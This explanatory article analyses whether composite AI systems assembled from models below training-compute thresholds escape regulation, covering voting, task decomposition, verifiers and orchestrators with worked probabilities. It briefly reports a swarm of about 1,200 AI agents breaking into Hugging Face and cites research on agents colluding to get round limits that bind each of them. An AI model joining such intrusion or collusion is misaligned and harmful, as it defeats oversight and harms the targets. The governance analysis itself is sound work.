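# Composite AI Systems Built from Models Below the Compute Thresholds

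## Composite systems and the training-compute trigger

A composite AI system is a group of AI models, or of running copies of one model, working together so that their joint output matters more than any single output. The best-known legal triggers for dangerous AI apply to one model at a time and depend only on how much computation the developer used to train it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds such a threshold has extra obligations to the authorities, mainly reports and safety tests.

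Suppose a company wants to find security holes in a large body of software. It downloads Qwen-2.5 72B, a language model whose weights the Chinese firm Alibaba published in 2024, and runs a thousand copies. A control program gives each copy one part of the job and the tools to read and run code, then collects the findings and sends the doubtful ones to another copy for review. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train notable models, estimates that Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth below the European threshold of 10^25. If the company adds two older models as reviewers, Qwen-2 (3.0 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-v2 (1.0 × 10^24), the three training runs total roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold even though no single model does.

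Commercial products already work this way. *Kimi K2.6*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's announcement of its April 2026 model, describes a "swarm" mode in which the model splits a task among up to 300 sub-agents that carry out 4,000 coordinated steps. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the company reports scores of 83.2 for the model alone and 86.3 for the swarm. Moonshot AI does not publish the model's training compute. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* reports that the earlier K2 base model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text and has an active size close to that of DeepSeek V3, about 37 billion parameters. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. Later training may have added substantially to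 that, so K2.6 is only a plausible example of a component below the threshold.

### Terms

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until they produce useful output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them, including calls to other models, as the system. It notes that regulators have not yet agreed on a boundary between the two. The international standard reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI system as an engineered system that contains a model and generates outputs for human-defined objectives. Under either definition, the company in the example has built one system, and the thousand-fold copying happens outside the model.

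An instance is one running copy of a model, so a thousand instances of the same model share one training run. Instances can be hard to count, however. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal for labelling AI systems, discusses the case in which two users merge their separate instances into a new one that carries the history of both.

An agent is an instance with a goal, tools and the ability to act over many steps. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. Here the orchestrator is the control program, but a model can also do this job, as K2.6 does. The operator is the person or organisation that assembles and runs the whole system.

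Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model before release, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is what the model uses afterwards, each time it answers. Both are totals, whereas a chip's speed is a rate. According to Heim and Koessler, Nvidia's A100, a common chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year.

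### Three kinds of composite system

The simplest composite system is many copies of one model. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes them as mostly clones. They were instances of a leading developer's frontier models, so the episode is evidence about groups of agents but not much about systems built from weak models. Training compute is easy to count for clones, because there is one training run however many copies the operator starts. Each copy adds inference compute. The dispute over clones is therefore about whether inference compute can substitute for training compute when every copy has the same knowledge and blind spots.

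When an operator combines different models, their strengths may complement one another, so it becomes reasonable to ask whether their training compute should be added together. Operators often mix models to save money. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, written for the code editor company Cursor, Lin (2026) set swarms with various mixes of models to rebuild the database program SQLite from scratch and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The comparison did not consider legal thresholds. A regulator worried about such a swarm would at least know which company to contact, because one company chose the models and runs them.

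Other composite systems consist of agents that belong to many owners and interact without an orchestrator or operator, and it is unclear where such a system ends. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares these agents to people in a financial market, who each act on private information and incentives while prices combine what they know. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence might first appear in such a network.

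Some products combine features of these kinds. Moonshot AI's "Claw Groups", a research preview, lets users bring agents from any device, running any model, into a shared workspace where K2.6 assigns the tasks. The agents have many owners, but someone runs the orchestrator, so a rule for operators could reach Claw Groups through that operator. Moonshot AI would still know little about how the users' models were trained.

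### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest defence of using training compute as the trigger. Much of their argument concerns timing. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan it closely and can estimate its compute before they start, then calculate the figure properly before release. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The compute figure also costs little to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design or data.

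Training compute also correlates with cost. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold that high exempts universities and most start-ups.

Training compute is linked to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, and researchers have fitted regular curves, known as scaling laws, to this relationship. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability on practical tasks, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, through misuse or because more people rely on the model. Heim and Koessler concede that every step is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it improves, abilities can appear in jumps, and the harm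 depends on who the attackers are and how well society defends itself.

For that reason they want the compute threshold to serve only as an initial filter. A model that crosses it draws regulators' attention, its developer tests it, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. Epoch AI's count, which runs through about mid-2025, found 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a database that now covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22.

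When a training-compute threshold determines which models are tested, the tests clear a harmless model that crosses it, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested unless a regulator selects it on other grounds. Heim and Koessler respond that developers cannot stay below the threshold without giving up capability, because with a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. That argument applies to a developer who shrinks a model, but it does not obviously apply to an operator who takes models that are already small and adds something to them afterwards.

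Heim and Koessler also considered improvements made after training. Techniques such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training for a purpose), better prompts and tools can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A 20-fold increase would bring Qwen-2.5 72B to the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above both the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler still advise regulators to count only the main training run, since the scaling laws describe that run, fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and recounting for every modified version would overwhelm everyone involved. They suggest that regulators instead account for enhancements when setting the threshold, perhaps with a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future techniques. Some of these techniques work better on larger models, so they expected no small model to "leapfrog"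 several generations.

The argument is sound as a claim about rank order, but a regulator who fears a particular ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, cares less about whether a larger model would do it even better. A tenfold margin also covers only part of a 5- to 20-fold range.

### Gains that do not come from training

Heim and Koessler wrote before late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which improve markedly when they use more computation on each answer. These models cast doubt on the assumption that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue against that assumption and divide what they call "non-model gains" into three categories.

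- Inference gain is the improvement that comes from spending more compute when the model is in use, on longer chains of reasoning or on many attempts in parallel.
- Systems gain is the improvement from what people build around a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of cooperating agents.
- Asset gain is the improvement from joining a model to something that its developers and testers lacked, for example classified data or specialised hardware.

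A composite system draws mainly on inference gain and systems gain. Both cost much less than a training run, and once someone publishes a recipe for coordinating agents, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues add that interactions among widely deployed systems may produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from the models. Interactions among agents with many different owners belong in this category.

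They address the objection that the underlying model still seems to set the limit, since most of the striking demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. One of their own examples is Big Sleep, a Google system that pairs a language model with a debugger and code browser and that found a previously unknown software flaw. They reply that frontier models may still set the limit while the capabilities available to everyone rise, so that more people can do dangerous things. They want to keep governing models and add other layers of governance. Heim and Koessler, who never meant governance to rely on compute alone, could accept most of that.

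### The worry as an argument

Put together, the concern about composite systems has four premises.

1. Models below the threshold can jointly match a model above it.
2. Groups of agents behave in ways that tests of single models miss.
3. Nobody counts the compute of the whole.
4. No law attaches to the whole.

If all four hold, an operator can run a system as dangerous as a regulated model without anyone having to report or test it. Either of the first two would be enough to make the system dangerous, and the other two describe the gap in oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, states that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if whatever people can train below the threshold stays harmless. Composite systems put the second of these conditions in doubt, even if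 nobody trains a new model.

The evidence that composite systems can match larger models is easy to overread. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, level with OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many reasoning attempts. But Epoch AI thinks o3-mini itself probably lies below the EU threshold of 10^25, so the result shows a small model matching a somewhat larger one that is probably also below the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown told an interviewer he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and instead credited the unreleased frontier model the agents ran on.

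The premise about group behaviour does not depend on compute thresholds. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, in which agents together get round limits that bind each of them, as well as errors that spread and secrets that leak between agents. It argues that single-agent tests cannot predict these failures. Hammond and colleagues, whose risk factors it draws on, were more cautious in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), writing that these risks differ from those of single agents but that most had not yet emerged. If the premise is true, it also weakens the later stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme, because a model that crosses the compute threshold and passes its tests alone could still misbehave alongside other agents.

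Running a thousand instances of a model adds nothing to its training compute. If they kept a thousand A100 chips busy for a year, they could use up to about 10^25 operations, which is the EU threshold for training a model, though real workloads run well short of a chip's peak. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU, US and British regimes and finds that all of them ignore inference. It is less clear that adding inference to the total would help, because the operations used to answer one customer's question do not make the model any better at the next, and a popular chatbot would run up an enormous total while posing no new danger.

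Some existing laws already apply to composite systems, so the premise that these systems escape regulation is false if read literally. Goemans and colleagues point out that product liability, data protection and sector rules apply to companies that build on other people's models, and the EU AI Act regulates certain high-risk uses of AI whatever the training compute. Ansari makes a narrower, defensible claim that threshold regimes regulate the trained model, so joining several smaller models together does not by itself trigger the duties that come with the threshold. For clones or a mixed team, legislators could in principle move those duties to the operator. For agents with many owners, they would first have to identify an operator.

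## How weaker models combine into a stronger system

Several methods let a group of weaker models outperform each of its members, and most working systems use more than one. Copies of a model can vote on an answer. An orchestrator can split a long task into steps small enough to check, or send each question to the model that handles it best. One model can propose answers while another tests them. Each method works only under fairly specific conditions, and the debate over sub-threshold systems is largely about how often dangerous tasks meet those conditions.

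### Voting among copies

The operator puts the same question to several instances, which answer without seeing one another's work, and a program returns the most common answer. The theory dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that chooses between two options by majority. Suppose there are n jurors, n is odd, and each juror is right with probability p regardless of what the others do. The majority is then right with probability

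P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways of picking the j jurors who are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises as the jury grows and approaches certainty.

If 11 instances are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right when at least six of them are. The chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.7^6 × 0.3^5, or 13.2%. The chances for exactly seven through eleven are 22.0%, 25.7%, 20.0%, 9.3% and 2.0%. Added together, these mean the majority is right 92.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a vote among three.

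Majority voting lowers accuracy when each instance is right less than half the time. For example, 11 instances that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time. But *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers to an open-ended problem often differ from one another, so the correct answer can win the most votes even if fewer than half of the instances find it. Voting removes the randomness from a model's answers but cannot supply facts that the model lacks. According to the same paper, as copies of one model are added, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

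### Splitting a task into checkable steps

In a long task, the orchestrator can hand each step to a separate instance, give it only the information it needs, and pass the result to the next one. The gain in reliability comes from checking the work at every step, and splitting the task does little by itself. Without checks, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all 100 steps of a task with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%, and a chain of 100 separate instances with the same accuracy does no better.

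Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model has an independent 1% chance of error on each, so that a single instance completes the task 36.6% of the time. If three instances attempt each step and the majority decides, a step fails only if at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.000298. The chance of completing all 100 steps is then 0.999702^100, or 97.1%. If the three instances instead each ran the whole chain and voted on the final results, the majority would be right only about 30% of the time, because each instance would be right only 36.6% of the time.

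Voting helps much less if the copies share some of their errors. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from steps on which every copy fails together. The vote is then unanimous and wrong on 0.5% of steps. On the others, each copy still errs independently about 0.5% of the time, and voting cuts that to 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³, or 0.000075. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.995 × 0.999925, or about 0.9949, and the whole chain succeeds 60.1% of the time. Even an unlimited number of voters would raise that only to 0.995^100, or 60.6%.

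Errors at different steps of a chain can also depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies agents that work out value added tax in five linked steps. The first step classifies the transaction, and a mistake there distorts the later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. If five steps are each 95% reliable and fail independently, the chain succeeds 77% of the time. It can succeed up to 95% of the time if all the failures fall on the same few hard cases, but less than 77% if agents garble information when they hand it over. Correlation between steps can therefore help a system, although it hurts when it occurs between models voting on the same step.

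### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest use of small models in this way. The researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin and Cognizant AI Lab, the research arm of an IT services company, applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so the 20-disk version takes 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

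The system, called MAKER, gives each move to a new agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt. No agent sees the rest of the history, so a long record of past moves cannot confuse it.

MAKER decides each move by collecting replies to the same prompt until one reply leads every other by k votes. For their analysis, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. If each reply is correct with probability p, the correct one then wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). From this they derive the margin that a task of s steps needs if the system is to finish without a single error with probability T:

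k = ln(T^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up to a whole number.

The margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per step and a 95% target, the formula gives a margin of three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The expected number of model calls is about s × k / (2p − 1), so the total cost grows as s × ln s, slightly faster than the task itself. For the 20-disk puzzle and a 95% target, the two formulas give these values:

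| Accuracy of one reply | Margin needed (k) | Calls per move | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |

The low cost depends on splitting the task into the smallest possible steps. If each agent makes m moves at a time, two replies count as votes for the same answer only when their whole sequences match, and the cost grows roughly as p^(−m), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, giving each agent a thousand moves instead of one would multiply the cost by more than 10,000.

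Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. Relatively small models without long reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors among the commercial models, but GPT-4.1 mini was better value for the price. The open 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team chose GPT-4.1 mini for the full run because its online service was more reliable. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1 mini's training compute, so the experiment shows what a cheap model can do, but not whether that model falls below any legal threshold.

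GPT-4.1 mini erred roughly once in a thousand moves, so a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes. With a margin of three, MAKER made none. Most moves needed only the first three replies. One move needed 18, and the paper's sample replies show why. In two of them, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. Both replies contained the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so the votes for that move were split between two answers.

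To reduce such shared mistakes, the system discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or had the wrong format. The error rate rose to about 10% among replies longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model had become confused and was reasoning in circles. Discarding replies made little difference to the average error rate, but mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

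The result depends on a task whose steps the researchers knew in advance. Every prompt contained the same procedure: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The agents had to apply this procedure correctly a million times without having to discover it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program also solves the puzzle. They wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, the invention of a plan. Because they knew the correct move at each step, they could also measure p before the run and set the margin accordingly, which an operator doing original work could not easily do.

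In preliminary experiments, the agents also split up the problems themselves. Some proposed ways to break up a multiplication problem, others voted on the proposals, and GPT-4.1 mini filled every role. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of six-digit ones. Schools teach how to break multiplication into steps, so this is weak evidence about tasks that have no written procedure.

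Meyerson and colleagues consider the approach a safety advantage because an agent that sees only one tiny step is easier to confine and audit, and independent agents on each step have less opportunity to collude. That may be true when the operator has good intentions, but limiting each agent to one step would also help a malicious operator, since the agent may have no way to recognise a harmful project and refuse.

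### Why shared errors limit the method

Votes can be correlated even if the voters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* attributes this to common causes, such as a misleading witness whom every juror hears. Copies of one model share all their training, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second comparison, of 349 open models on questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, against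 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. This suggests that shared errors reduce the benefit of voting somewhat less for weaker models, although almost every pair in both comparisons agreed more often than chance would predict.

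*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. The panel mixed nine small and large models from seven families, ranging from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged whether one sentence followed from another. If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, n voters carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli measured ρ at 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

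The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap. The reference answers were majority opinions among 100 people, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the panel was also worth only two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

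*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on dividing up problems, proves that correlation can either slow the gains from voting or stop them, a difference that matters to a regulator. If a shared factor makes a question harder for everyone but still leaves each voter more likely right than wrong, a large enough group will almost certainly get it right. If the factor makes each voter more likely wrong than right, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer. As the group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions of this second kind. The shared errors in the 100-step example are an extreme case, since every copy is certain to fail on those steps.

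How much a system gains from voting depends on the kind of mistakes its members make. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. Voting removes occasional slips like these. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes the opposite case. When several of its 15 models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. A composite system of small models can be extremely reliable at work its members already do well, but it gains much less where they share a misconception.

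### Routing to specialists

A router tries to pick the model in a group that will answer a question correctly, then returns that model's answer. *xRouter* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a small model with seven billion parameters either answers a question itself or names one or more outside models to call. A separate program makes the calls and collects the replies. Training teaches the small model when a better answer is worth the price of an outside call.

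A router that selects a single answer to each question can do no better than the best model available for that question, so the gain depends on how much the models' strengths differ. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) calculated the maximum gain for frontier models on 14 benchmarks. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark. A perfect router would by definition average 100%, a gain of 2.4 points, and would need only one other model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This calculation picks one model per benchmark. Picking one for each question could gain more, as the 98.4% figure for Colombian law suggests, but always picking correctly would in effect require working out the answer.

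Splitting a question before routing it is one way around this limit. *SciOrch* (2026) trained an orchestrator to send parts of scientific problems to commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In six of nine disciplines, the orchestrator relied most on the model that was best at answering whole questions alone. In the other three it favored a different model, because a model that is second-best on the whole question may still be the best at reading its diagram. These models were frontier or near-frontier when they were released.

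An operator can also combine models without a central router. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the right to act next. Agents earned money when their actions helped complete a task, and those that kept wasting turns eventually dropped out. On a set of mathematics problems, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 57% after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. Llama 3.1 comes in several sizes, and Meta trained the largest with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the experiment is relevant to models below the European threshold only if the team used a smaller version.

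### Separate generators and verifiers

For many problems it is easier to check an answer than to find one. A generator model proposes many candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects each, and the system returns one the verifier accepted. The verifier may be another model or an ordinary program, such as a test that runs a piece of code.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) breaks the chance of success into two factors, the probability that the verifier accepts something and the probability that an accepted answer is correct. Let the generator be right with probability p, and let the verifier accept correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. Any one candidate is accepted with probability a = pτ + (1 − p)f. If each candidate and verdict is independent of the rest, N candidates give a success rate of

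[1 − (1 − a)^N] × pτ/a.

Suppose a weak generator is right only 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 13.5% of all answers (9% that are correct and 4.5% that are wrong), so two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. If the system generates 30 candidates and returns one that the verifier accepts, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one is accepted, and the system succeeds about 66% of the time. Generating more candidates cannot raise the success rate above 67%. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, 30 candidates would give a 94% success rate, and more would push it towards 100%.

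False acceptances therefore matter far more than missed correct answers once generating candidates takes little compute. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point and adds that weak verifiers often have high false-acceptance rates. Having verifiers vote doesn't necessarily help. If a wrong answer is plausible enough that each verifier accepts it 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent verifiers will accept it about 75% of the time.

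Verifiers also suffer from shared errors. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of wrong answers. If its misses were random, three checks would let through only 0.1%. If it always misses the same 10%, three checks still let through 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that real verifiers fall between these extremes, and that the errors that get through are those the generator tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. Operators should therefore test a verifier on the generator's mistakes, because a verifier that catches random errors well may still miss these. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their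 correct answers wrong where its own answers were wrong.

The best verifiers are programs that test an answer directly, and such programs exist for some of the abilities that worry regulators. A program can test a software attack by running it on a copy of the software, and Google's Big Sleep depends on this kind of check. Biological weapons have no equally easy and reliable test, so generating many candidates would help a weak model much less there.

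### When the orchestrator becomes the strongest part

Voting and verification both take place within a plan, so if the plan is wrong, the system will fail even if every worker performs its step correctly. *QED* (2026), an open-source system that writes mathematical proofs, tries again with the same plan when a proof fails because of a mistake in carrying it out, but has another agent draw up a new plan when the approach itself is unsound. Deciding which kind of failure occurred requires an understanding of the whole problem.

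Several experiments have varied the orchestrator and the workers separately. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the workers were instances of Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model. The system solved 80.0% of its test tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was also the orchestrator, and 57.0% when the orchestrator was Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for the job raised its result to 68.5%. Gemini 3 Flash working as a single agent solved 49.1%. A weak orchestrator therefore lost much, but not all, of the advantage of strong workers, and inexpensive fine-tuning recovered some of it.

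*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested systems built entirely from small models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. An eight-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned at length before acting scored 23.0 with 1.7-billion-parameter workers and 23.6 with 32-billion-parameter workers. The paper calls these systems "planner-limited rather than executor-limited". Letting the small orchestrator reason for longer helped more than using a larger one, so the orchestrator's inference compute mattered as well as its size. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings of orchestrators and specialist workers in agents that manage buildings, and likewise found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. With a strong orchestrator, lightweight specialists did nearly as well as large ones.

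These results give an operator a reason to spend more on the orchestrator and less on the workers. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who favour systems of deliberately limited agents, identify this as a danger to their own proposal in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. If the orchestrator must be fully general and have access to all the information and tools, it brings back the single powerful model at a higher level. They suggest giving each orchestrator a narrow role, having several independent orchestrators check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. Each remedy restricts what the system can plan by itself, so a reckless operator would be less likely to adopt it than a careful one.

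In some systems, a weaker model directs stronger ones. The eight-billion-parameter orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) can call GPT-5 and other large models as tools. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a similar system. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models trained to direct "more powerful" frontier models and advertises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Because both systems include stronger models, neither shows that sub-threshold models can match a model above the threshold.

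Meyerson and colleagues came closest to building a strong system from only weak models, by supplying the plan themselves. Other operators could take a plan from a textbook, a human expert or a published recipe. They could also ask a frontier model for the plan once and then run the remaining million steps on small models. The frontier model would then account for a negligible share of the system's compute and might not be part of the running system.

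## What experiments show about capability gains and losses

The worry about composite systems rests first on the premise that models below a compute threshold can together match a model above it. A direct test would compare a system built only from models known to be below the threshold with a single model known to be above it, and report how much inference compute each used. Hardly any experiment does all of this. The people who run them want better or cheaper systems and have no reason to consider legal thresholds, and many use commercial models whose developers keep the training compute secret.

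Open models are easier to compare with the thresholds. By the rule of thumb applied to Kimi K2, a model with eight billion parameters would need about 208 trillion tokens of training text to reach the European threshold of 10^25. That is about 13 times what Moonshot AI used for K2, so a model of that size is almost certainly below the threshold. A model with 110 billion active parameters would reach it with about 15 trillion tokens, so it is a borderline case. Any model below the European threshold is also below the American one of 10^26.

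### Six models, or one model six times

In 2024 a combination of open models appeared to beat OpenAI's best model. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put each question to six open models, then gave all six answers to each model to write an improved one. One of the six, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, combined the second-round answers into a final one. This takes 13 model calls per question instead of one.

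"Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities" tested a mixture of six models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 judges whether a system's answer is better than a reference answer. After a correction for length, the mixture won 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 51.3% for the best of the six models alone. A cheaper version of the mixture, with seven model calls, won 59.3%. All six models were trained with less than 10^25 operations, unless Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-110B, the largest by active parameters, on as much text as Moonshot AI used a year later. GPT-4o was probably trained with more than 10^25, though OpenAI has not published a figure. On its face, this result supports the premise that a system built from models below the threshold can outperform a model above it.

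AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and small models can learn to write answers that judges like. A fine-tuned version of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 later reached a win rate of 76.7% without help from other models. That was 19 points above GPT-4o, so a high score is weak evidence of the abilities that worry regulators. On MT-Bench, a second test graded by GPT-4, the mixture of models scored 9.25 out of 10, between GPT-4o at 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo at 9.31. The mixture's score varied by about 0.10 between runs, so the three were about level.

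Wang and colleagues credited the gain partly to diversity, since six different models did better than six answers from one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They kept the seven-call design and the same final model, but took all six first answers from the strongest member, WizardLM-2-8x22B. That system had a 65.7% win rate on AlpacaEval, against 59.1% for their run of the six-model mixture. The results seem to differ because the two papers sampled different models. Wang and colleagues' figure for six answers from one model, 56.7%, matches their figure for Qwen1.5-110B in that role. In the same paper, WizardLM scored 63.8% in that role, ahead of the mixture's 61.3%.

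Li and colleagues then tested three small models, which specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics, on questions with definite right answers. Two of the three have seven billion parameters, and all were trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. On each subject, having the specialist answer six times and then combine its own answers beat all 13 mixtures of models they tried. This improved on asking the specialist once by only 2.9 points on general knowledge, 3.1 on code and 0.2 on mathematics, and it requires knowing which model is best for the job. When Li and colleagues pooled the three subjects into one test, two mixtures came out ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

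Their explanation is that a mixture gains from variety and loses from weak members, and that the loss is usually larger. An operator will therefore often get the most from a set of sub-threshold models by using the inference compute on the best one, unless the others are about as good and make different mistakes.

### Where groups of agents help

Answering a question in one go is an easy case for a group of models, because no member has to wait for another or react to what it did. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested groups on longer tasks, in which a model has to take many steps and respond to what it finds. The team, from Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. It used nine commercial models, three each from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The companies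 do not publish these models' training compute, so the results cannot be classed as above or below a compute threshold. Every form of organisation had the same prompts and tools and about the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a group could not do better simply by using more compute.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
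- In a centralised group, an orchestrator hands work to three agents and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised group, three agents debate for three rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets the agents message one another.

The table gives the average success rate of one agent on each test and the relative change with a group of agents. The 81% gain on the financial test means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

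| Test | Task | One agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|---|
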